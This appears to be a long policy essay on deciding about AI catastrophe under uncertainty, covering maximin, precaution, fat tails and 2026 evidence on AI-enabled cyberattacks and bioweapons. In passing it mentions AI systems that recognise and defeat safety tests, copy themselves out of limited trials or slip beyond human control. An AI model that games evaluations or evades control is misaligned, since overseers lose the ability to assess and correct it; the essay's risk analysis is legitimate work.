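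This is a serious objection to expected value when the stakes have no limit, but it isn't a reason to leave AI alone. Someone who accepts such calculations has to apply them to both options. AI might, as Cowen hopes, help people survive some other threat, and a one in a billion chance of that would also be worth a million lives. With infinite stakes on both sides, the calculation can't rank the options. A government can avoid the problem by limiting how much any outcome counts, or by ignoring outcomes that fall below a plausibility threshold.

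Most people who worry about AI also don't describe the chance of catastrophe as tiny. Alexander puts extinction at 33%. Buying fire insurance because of a 1% danger is not Pascal's wager, and neither is spending public money because of a 1% danger to the whole population. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this and turn to ordinary catastrophes in the same passage. A 1% chance of losing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. They say a government that believed this figure would have to consider drastic measures, such as stopping the development of AI. They then object that nobody has justified the 1%, which is an objection to the evidence and is unrelated to Pascal's wager.

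Large stakes make weak evidence more dangerous, because any error in the probability is multiplied by the stakes. At a probability of 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, compared with 80 million at 1%, and the forecasters' arguments may support both figures equally well. Officials may also misread such numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They would rather experts say plainly that they are worried than put a number on a vague fear, since officials will interpret the number as a vague fear anyway.

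A danger can dominate policy even when nobody has calculated the risk. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that people begin by assuming that AGI might exist one day and end by treating it as a given. It complains that this assumption then constrains every other policy choice. For instance, a ministry that bases every decision on a future superintelligence may neglect a benefits system that wrongly refuses people money today. A separate budget for each problem would prevent that and let work on the distant danger continue.

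### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose reducing uncertainty where possible and preparing society for harm that nobody has foreseen. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call for more research on how criminals use AI, because the main public database of incidents relies on news reports, which cover only some of what happens. They also ask governments to tell researchers what evidence would be useful for policy, and to consider how any new rule would affect what people can learn. For example, outside researchers can study open models, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model it keeps on its own computers.

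By resilience they mean society's ability to suffer a shock and keep functioning, the quality that Kay also recommends. They sort the measures into four groups:

- Strengthening society in general, for instance by protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical experts in government and transparency requirements for developers.
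- Preparing directly for harm from AI, with early warning systems, mandatory accident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They say the first three groups of measures would help whatever happens with AI. Some of these measures, such as transparency and reporting requirements, are compulsory. So they use "do not restrict" to mean that the state may make developers disclose information but should be very reluctant to stop them from building or releasing models.

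The measures that spread AI more widely, however, conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's own test of robustness, which favours policies that do no harm if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course. Changing course may be impossible, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Someone who expects a superintelligence has as much reason to reject this part of the programme as Narayanan and Kapoor have to reject licensing, since each side would be asking the other to accept a danger based on a forecast the other does not believe.

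In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions would achieve little anyway. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to control more and more of what people may build and publish. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. The government later dropped most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking. They reasonably ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

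A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this, and say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit the change will not be smooth and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. In biology, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and governments to track dangerous substances, since an attacker needs materials and skill as well as information. These steps would also help against an attack that used no AI.

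But resilience can't replace prevention for every kind of harm. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction, so resilience could only help there by stopping a smaller failure from spreading. Whether it could do so against a system far more capable than people depends on whether people could control that system. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about this with the AI Futures Project, which accepts that human control is valuable in the early stages but doubts that it would hold against such a system.

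Resilience is also difficult in practice because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US government is not known for its competence at such work, and they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides support. They warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well. Until it funds resilience, a government that follows only their advice against restrictions is in practice doing nothing.

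## Testing arguments that uncertainty is a reason for caution

Some people argue that if nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is, society should protect itself against one. In its weak form, the argument is only that people should take unproven dangers into account, which nearly every decision theory already requires. In its strong form, the uncertainty is itself a reason for protective measures, and that claim needs a defence.

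### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The American philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its most influential defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society before they know whether they will be rich or poor in it, and argued that they should pick rules that make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls did not recommend maximin for decisions in general. He thought it suited situations with three features:

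- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The person cares little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls added that the case for maximin is strongest when a situation has all three features to the highest degree.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argues that a government should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds and have little use for another $50, you would be foolish to take the first gamble. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million,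 you might well take the first gamble.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to the principle, says the crops now look like a badly dated example. The example also shows how easily people can misjudge the second condition, because cheaper food matters a great deal to anyone who does not have enough to eat. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different criticism, that a handful of separate precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does.

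### Whether AI meets the conditions

Human extinction through AI fairly well meets the first condition for using maximin, that nobody has reliable probabilities. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the forecasting tournament. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of extinction say the risk is unclear and therefore can't be discounted, not that extinction is likely. But uncertainty can also be too deep for maximin, which compares the worst outcomes of each option. Carpenter and colleagues hold that people cannot conceive of all the relevant events in frontier AI. If so, nobody can be sure what those worst outcomes are.

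AI meets the third condition most easily, since hardly anyone could accept extinction.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein holds that a society that eliminated AI's worst cases would lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A government decides for both healthy people with secure incomes, who may care little about those gains, and parents of children with incurable diseases, who may care about them more than anything else.

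Climate policy shows what evidence for this condition might look like. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, put the cost of deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions at between 1.8% and 4.2% of GDP, with a middle estimate equal to about one year's economic growth. People can decide whether they mind losing that much. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because both the benefits and the danger would come from systems that haven't been built. Someone who says that the future of AI is too uncertain for probabilities can't also be confident that people would miss little by giving up AI.

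The condition is much easier to meet for some measures than for others. Society would lose very little by keeping AI systems out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A safety test before release might delay a company by a few months. A permanent ban on every system more capable than today's would forfeit whatever benefits those systems could have brought. Gardiner's principle can therefore give strong support to the first measure but hardly any to the ban.

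### Sunstein on the objections to maximin

Critics call the argument trivial because people don't need a philosophical principle to know that they should pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that real disputes are about costly precautions, and for those he asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He would not ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year merely because it might instead lose $10 million, although maximin would require a ban.

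An official can often answer Sunstein's two questions without probabilities if she knows roughly how much better or worse each outcome is. In the illustrative payoffs, restricting AI avoids a loss of 980 if AI is unsafe and gives up a gain of 60 if it is safe. But simply comparing these amounts gives the same answer as assuming that safe and unsafe AI are equally likely, which Sunstein himself calls arbitrary. The comparison is more convincing when the loss is much larger than the gain. With these payoffs, restricting AI has the higher expected payoff if the probability that AI is unsafe is above about 5.8%. If the loss were a thousand times the gain, that threshold would be about 0.1%.

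Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new drug that will probably save thousands of lives, though experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein replies that the economists' objection assumes known probabilities. Under pure Knightian uncertainty nobody knows the odds, so someone who follows maximin is not turning down good ones.

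He concedes that the objection has force when the probability has bounds. Suppose officials know that the chance of unsafe AI is between 0.02% and 0.05%. For expected value to favor restriction, they would have to multiply the catastrophic loss by 120 to 300, and few people are that cautious about anything else.

A milder dislike of risk may still justify some caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views that give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes, and argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for precaution than avoiding unknown odds. On that view, people would have reason to be careful about AI even if they knew the exact probability of disaster. Uncertainty would then matter less to the case for caution than many supporters of caution think.

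Sunstein thinks Knightian uncertainty exists, but he grants that pure cases are rare, because regulators can usually find a frequency or at least say that the probability of a danger lies between, say, 1% and 5%. He thinks people are living with some of these rare cases now. For example, he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years.

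His own strongest objection is that maximin could exhaust a society's budget. He imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that could each become a catastrophe, with no known probabilities. It faces as many others that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Removing any hazard is expensive. If the society followed maximin, it would spend its money on the possible catastrophes and might have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event with a 90% chance of happening.

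Maximin may not help a society choose which catastrophes to prevent. If the society can remove only three of twenty equally terrible hazards, its worst possible outcome stays the same, so maximin gives no reason to remove the three. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that no policy rules out the worst pandemic, so comparing worst cases doesn't help a policymaker decide whether to buy vaccines, masks or better ventilation.

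Sunstein ends with a qualified defence of maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and the cautious choice does not itself bring very large losses. In harder cases he thinks people have to use judgement and consider the best outcomes too, because a new technology may bring very large benefits. But when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he names AI among the examples. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

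### The worse the disaster, the lower the bar

Caution can be justified without maximin. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends the simpler rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Break-even analysis supports this rule. A $1 million safeguard against a $100 million accident is worth buying if the accident's probability is above 1%. If the accident would cost $100 billion, that threshold falls to one in 100,000.

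Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people already guard against some mistakes more than others. An emergency room treats many healthy patients as possible heart attack cases because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price infers that dismissing the danger of extinction through AI requires a far stronger case than warning of it. He wrote the essay in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, and he does not claim that the warnings are correct.

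Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its rocket seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated it at about one in 100. Price acknowledges that the AI case is less clear, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about.

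For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a system that threatens the human species, based on air travel. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He doesn't say whether the limit applies to each new model, each year or the whole future. To show from experience alone that a failure rate is below one in ten million, engineers would also need about 30 million trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many trials on a new kind of AI, so experience alone could never show that its risk is below the limit.

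The rule still works if the response places little burden on people, because the probability threshold for acting can then be very low. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects, in a discussion of AI systems that might be able to suffer, that precaution needs such a threshold and that people often can't tell whether a system is above or below it. That is easier to judge when the threshold is very low. An official may have no idea whether the chance of extinction is above 5%, yet be quite sure that nobody has shown it to be below one in ten million.

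But the more a response costs, the higher the probability of harm needed to justify it. An emergency room gives a patient with chest pain a quick test, but it does not operate on every such patient. Similarly, governments should pay for research into extinction through AI and for monitoring of the most capable systems at almost any probability of extinction, but an expensive ban requires a much higher probability. Phillips-Robins argues that officials can choose suitable thresholds for different dangers only by using numbers, so they might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. He is right that they need to know the costs and losses, but break-even analysis does not require an exact probability.

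### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that a possible catastrophe can make cost-benefit analysis fail. Phillips-Robins introduces the idea with share prices. If monthly changes in American share prices followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the largest rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been about 16% and the largest fall about 15%. The largest rise was actually 50.3% and the largest fall 26.4%. Distributions in which extremes are this common have "fat tails".

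Weitzman's argument was about climate change. Scientists estimated a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Nobody knows whether the estimate follows a normal distribution or has a fat tail. A normal distribution gives little chance of more than six degrees, while a fat tail puts the chance of more than ten degrees above 1%.

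Not knowing how widely a quantity varies is enough to make extreme values more likely. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.9, the chance of a value above ten is less than one in a trillion. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, the chance of a value above ten rises to about one in 660, and almost all of that comes from the possibility that the analyst has misjudged the spread.

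Weitzman combined fat tails with the usual assumption that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose welfare is −1 divided by income, with present income set at 1. Each further halving of income then hurts about twice as much as the one before. If each is also half as likely, the expected loss never stops growing:

| Income falls to | Chance | Welfare lost | Chance × loss |
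|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.015 |
| 1/8 | 0.25% | 7 | 0.0175 |
| 1/16 | 0.125% | 15 | 0.0188 |

Every further row adds nearly 0.02, so the total grows without limit. This is the pattern behind Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all its income to remove a remote possibility of ruin. The result depends on both assumptions. If each halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be about 0.027, a finite number that an agency could use.

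The main reply is that no loss can be infinite. Phillips-Robins points out that extinction limits how large a loss can be, and that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. He admits that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. In the table, setting it at about a thousandth of present income gives an expected loss of 0.18, and setting it at about a millionth gives 0.38.

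For AI, the theorem bears more on harms of unknown size than on extinction. A cyberattack might cost a thousand times more than any on record, and an analyst who leaves out that possibility may miss most of the expected loss. The size of the loss from extinction is fixed, so the expected loss depends only on the average probability, not on how uncertain that probability is. If a 0.1% chance and a 10% chance are equally credible, the expected loss is the same as for a definite chance of 5.05%.

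### Unpleasant surprises

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend caution in cases of ignorance. A regulator who has often discovered hazards too late can infer that there are probably more, even without being able to describe them. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known hazards will make poorly understood projects look better than they are, and the precautionary principle can correct this bias.

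In a numerical example of their model, a regulator considers a project worth 100. She knows that it has a 10% chance of causing damage and thinks the damage would cost 200, so she values the project at 80. She does not know that in 40% of such projects the damage would cost 5,000. A study costing 10 would reveal which kind of project she has.

| What the regulator does | Average result |
|---|---|
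| Approves without a study | −112 |
| Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Pays for a study and approves unless it finds the larger hazard | 38 |

Under the strong form of the principle, she excludes every option open to unpleasant surprises, as long as a secure option exists. She would reject the project and refuse even the study, since the study might lead her to reject the project and so waste 10. Grant and Quiggin consider this too conservative. Their modified form allows an option if it includes a fallback that keeps the loss small, and they prove that it does better than the strong form whenever the chance of an unpleasant surprise is below 50%. In this example, it does better as long as the chance of finding the larger hazard is below 87.5%.

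The burden of proof also matters when a company proposes the project, because the company receives the 100 and the public suffers the damage. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the company has no reason to pay for one, since it would expect 50 with a study and 100 without. If she rejects every unstudied project, the company expects 50 with a study and nothing without, so even a company that cares only about profit will look for hazards. This is a good reason to make AI developers test their systems before release, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. However, the tests must be able to find the hazard, and a system that can recognise a test may defeat it.

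Quiggin turned the theory into three questions about climate change: where the surprises may lie, which option is free of them, and what people could fall back on. Carrying on as before could bring severe surprises in the climate. The costs of cutting emissions were fairly well understood, so he treated stabilising the climate as the secure option. If a surprise came anyway, governments could plant trees on a large scale or start a crash programme to cut emissions, provided the change was not sudden and catastrophic.

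The questions are harder to answer for AI. Developing more capable systems could clearly bring surprises. A halt would leave people with systems they know better, but a halt in one country might shift research to less careful developers elsewhere, and nobody knows how much people would lose by giving up the later systems. The fallback, a limited trial, may not contain a system that can copy itself.

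The central premise also needs evidence. Past discoveries support the claim that unknown possibilities exist, but they do not show that most of them are bad. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that surprises can be favourable. Their main examples are environmental, and a large unplanned change to a fragile natural system will probably do harm. But new technologies have also brought pleasant surprises, such as X-rays, which a physicist discovered while studying something else.

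In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) show exactly what the premise must establish. They give each possible state of the world a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski also include one residual state for everything that nobody has described. The official does not know what either option would yield in that state, but she may be able to put limits on how much the two outcomes would differ.

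Suppose she gives safe AI a weight of 1, unsafe AI 0.03 and the residual state 0.1. On the described states alone, proceeding leads restriction by 60 − 0.03 × 980 = 30.6. Two rules then give these results:

| How much better restriction is in the residual state | Highest weighted total | Smallest weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 1,000 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0 to 1,000 | No ranking | Restrict |
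| −1,200 to 1,000 | No ranking | Proceed |

To justify restriction, the official therefore needs more than the possibility that surprises favour it. Under the first rule, she needs reason to believe that restriction would be better by at least 306 in the circumstances nobody has described. Under the second, she needs a limit on how badly restriction could turn out. Dominitz and Manski admit that choosing a weight for the residual state may be difficult, and they have not yet tested whether decision-makers find the method useful.

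Maximin can still fail if an official replaces a yes-or-no plausibility threshold with weights meant to make far-fetched scenarios count for less. Dominitz and Manski find that if all the outcomes have positive values, a scenario with a weight of zero becomes the worst case for every option. A scenario she considers impossible would then make all her options look equal.

### Catastrophes on both sides

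All these arguments become weaker if caution can also end in catastrophe. Phillips-Robins gives several examples of risk on both sides. Research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. The illustrative payoffs left this out, because the worst result of restricting AI was only −20. Add the possibility of a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop:

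| | The AI is safe | The AI is unsafe | Only advanced AI can stop a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 50 |
| Restrict | 40 | −20 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin no longer favours restriction. The Hurwicz rule favours proceeding unless all the weight is on the worst case, because proceeding has the better best outcome. Minimax regret now favours proceeding too, because the largest regret from proceeding is 980, compared with 1,050 from restriction. Gardiner's principle does not apply, since Rawls's second condition assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum.

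Price's low bar is met by the pandemic as well as the unsafe AI, because nobody has shown that the pandemic's probability is below one in ten million. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from the human right to life, but the people an AI-designed vaccine would save have that right too. If both options have fat enough tails, Weitzman's calculation gives an infinite expected loss for each, so it cannot rank them.

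His assumption about income does treat gains and losses differently. If welfare equals −1 divided by income, unlimited wealth would add only as much welfare as halving income would remove. Someone who accepts this should be wary of gambling on AI for wealth alone. The assumption is less relevant to the hope that AI will prevent deaths, because a person who survives a pandemic gains more than extra income.

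However, two possible catastrophes need not be equally likely. If the chance of unsafe AI is 10%, restricting AI has the higher expected value as long as the chance of the pandemic is below about 4.4%. The pandemic would have to be as deadly as an AI catastrophe, resist every remedy other than AI, and arrive while the restriction was in force, and each requirement makes it less likely. An official who can defend such a comparison has a reason to restrict AI, but that reason depends on evidence about the two dangers, so she can no longer claim that nothing is known about their likelihood.

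She can also change the options, for example by exempting systems for designing vaccines from the restriction. That might bring the restriction's worst outcome back close to −20, and maximin would favour it again. She would then have to check whether the exemption is safe, because a system that can design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen.

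## Classifying cyber, biological and loss-of-control catastrophes on the evidence of 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess several kinds of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The evidence about these three differs a good deal, so each needs its own classification. The procedure for each is to state the event, try to list its outcomes, look for data or a tested model, decide whether the evidence supports a number, a range or neither, and choose a rule that can work with the result.

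### A large cyberattack

Much of the best evidence on AI and cyberattacks in 2026 comes from British agencies, so it makes sense to classify a British event: "Before the end of 2030, an attack that AI systems carry out or substantially assist cuts off electricity or water to at least ten million people in the United Kingdom for a week, under the laws and developers' practices of December 2026." This definition covers attacks by criminals who use AI tools and by an AI agent acting on its own initiative. It excludes thefts of data and money, which are far more common.

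Planners can list the outcomes fairly well. Storms and accidents have cut off power and water before, so hospitals and food suppliers know roughly how a week without either would affect them. Planners know less about how a failure would spread from one network to another. But a government choosing between defences can sort every outcome by how many people lose their supplies and for how long.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has measured how well AI can attack computer networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take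 control of a fictional company's research systems without being told how. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

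Twelve successes in twelve runs do justify a probability. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AISI can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network, as configured, at least three times in four. This risk is quantifiable, but the event is very narrow. Because all twelve runs targeted the same network, they can't be used to estimate what share of British companies the model could break into. For that, AISI would have to test it on many networks that resemble those companies' networks.

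Zero Energy differs from a real company's network, and no one has worked out whether the differences made the models' task easier or harder overall. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services and no real users. All these conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks, and some made the models' task easier. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber threats, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity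 test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' results.

AISI was also surprised when GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy on the first try. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Few forecasters have better access to frontier models than AISI. If it could misjudge a test result less than a year ahead, nobody has much basis for giving a narrow range for the probability of a national blackout by 2030.

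Real attacks supply a different kind of evidence. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people and had to take several services offline in late November. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that payments continued as normal and that the department had no evidence of a leak of personal details. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack appeared to have been assisted by AI tools. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding, so we cannot yet be sure that this attack belongs in a count of AI-assisted attacks.

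The counts that exist concern attacks of all kinds. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These are frequencies of precursors, meaning events that might come before a catastrophe. To get from them to the catastrophe, an analyst needs to know what share of serious incidents would grow into one:

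| Share of nationally significant incidents that become a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in a year with 80 such incidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.008% |

If none of the 80 became a catastrophe, that is good evidence only against a catastrophic share above about 4%, which would already mean several catastrophes a year. A longer record would help if the attacks stayed the same, but the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, just after its reporting year ended. It says the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lack, though their attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper. That would mainly raise the number of incidents. No one has data on whether it also raises the share that become catastrophes.

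Better attack tools do not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, because defenders can use them too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and became standard tools for defenders. They concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

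The NCSC also forecasts that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. It thinks attackers are "likely" by then to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across that infrastructure, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports. An older NCSC assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, explains that such terms refer to set ranges of likelihood. On the scale that British intelligence analysts share, "likely" means 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

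These ranges describe what the analysts believe. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessments draw partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence excludes 70% or 95%. The forecasts also concern precursors to catastrophe. A single gang could fulfil the ransomware forecast by using AI-written malware to lock one hospital's records, without causing a blackout.

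The smaller attacks therefore fall under bounded uncertainty, or soon could, because agencies can count them and compare forecasts with results. The national blackout falls under Knightian uncertainty. Its outcomes are easy to list, but neither AISI's tests nor the NCSC's counts narrow its probability to a range useful for a decision. The models of AI-assisted cybercrime discussed earlier do not narrow it either, because they leave out the rare, most damaging attacks.

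Break-even analysis still works for many defences. Suppose a programme to disconnect old control systems from the internet costs £500 million a year and would halve the chance of a £200 billion catastrophe. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.5% a year. If the programme also prevents £400 million of ordinary damage a year, the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. The NCSC mostly recommends measures that also prevent ordinary damage. Fixing known flaws within hours, taking offline any system that nobody can monitor and keeping tested backups would all help against criminals who do not use AI.

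A restriction on releasing the models themselves is harder to justify in this way. The NCSC expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because such models have lagged the frontier by four to six months. A restriction would delay wider access to those abilities by about that long. This pace also limits how long any classification stays valid, and the NCSC advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

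### A biological attack

For biology, the event might be: "Under the laws and developers' practices of December 2026, a person or group makes and releases a pathogen with substantial help from an AI system before the end of 2030 and kills at least 100,000 people." "Substantial help" is hard to judge because almost any future attacker will have used a chatbot for something. For policy, it is more useful to estimate how much AI raises the probability of such an attack.

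Sorting the outcomes by number of deaths gives a complete list, and natural epidemics have shown what many of those outcomes look like. But Carpenter and colleagues ask what a biological weapon designed with AI would look like and how an attacker might deploy it, and they have no ready answer. A health ministry needs that answer to stockpile a vaccine against one particular disease, but not to buy masks, improve ventilation and monitor hospitals for unusual illnesses, because those measures help against many diseases.

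In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, the link that people worry about most. They asked 153 novices to carry out tasks that resembled parts of producing a virus. About half had access to AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group. Pooling the results for the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

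These figures do not establish whether AI helps. The completion rates differ by only one person, which could easily be due to chance, and the interval around the 1.4 estimate includes both a drop of a quarter and a rise to more than double. Small effects on single tasks could also compound. If an attack required five independent tasks and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. That multiplier would be about 0.2 at the low end of the interval and about 120 at the high end.

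The completion rates do count against the larger of these multipliers. If AI had made completing the series five times as likely, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished it, but only about four did. So the trial limits only the estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with these tasks under these conditions.

Hong and colleagues did not measure the effect of any newer model, and the cyber tests show how quickly such a result can become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every run, and its successor solved it in every run that it completed. A trial of the older cyber model would have been a poor guide to the newer one, although this does not show that biology has seen a similar jump. Hong and colleagues' trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist, or a group with money and several years to spend, may need less help or may be able to make much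 better use of it.

Much of what an attacker has to do, such as obtaining materials and specialised equipment, lies outside the laboratory tasks. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest that examined an earlier stage, planning. Teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model, and the model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. That is mildly reassuring about the models of the time, but Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might have found a deadlier plan later, or another way to use the model for harm.

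The trial also says nothing about how often anyone would try. In simple terms, the expected number of such attacks in a year is

number of groups that try × chance that a group succeeds × chance that a success kills 100,000 people

The trial concerns only part of the middle term, and it estimates how much AI changes that term, not how large the term is. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, a yearly probability of 0.01% becomes 0.014% and one of 1% becomes 1.4%, so an analyst who does not know the starting probability cannot know the resulting one.

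The starting figure can't be read off the historical record either. Suppose the relevant record covers fifty years and contains no attack of this size. That is good evidence only against a rate above about 6% a year, and a 6% annual rate would mean about a one-in-five chance of an attack over four years. The record also covers a period when would-be attackers had no AI to consult.

The evidence justifies neither a number nor a useful range, so this is Knightian uncertainty. The blackout has a large and growing record of precursors, but serious biological attacks are so rare that agencies have almost no cases to count.

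Cheap precautions are still easy to defend. Suppose screening orders for synthetic genetic material costs $100 million a year and would stop one in ten attacks that would each kill a million people. If a government values a life at $10 million, each attack would cause a loss of $10 trillion, so the screening is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.01%. Nobody has shown that the chance is lower than that. Screening also comes close to meeting the conditions for Gardiner's precautionary principle, because society gives up little by checking who orders what.

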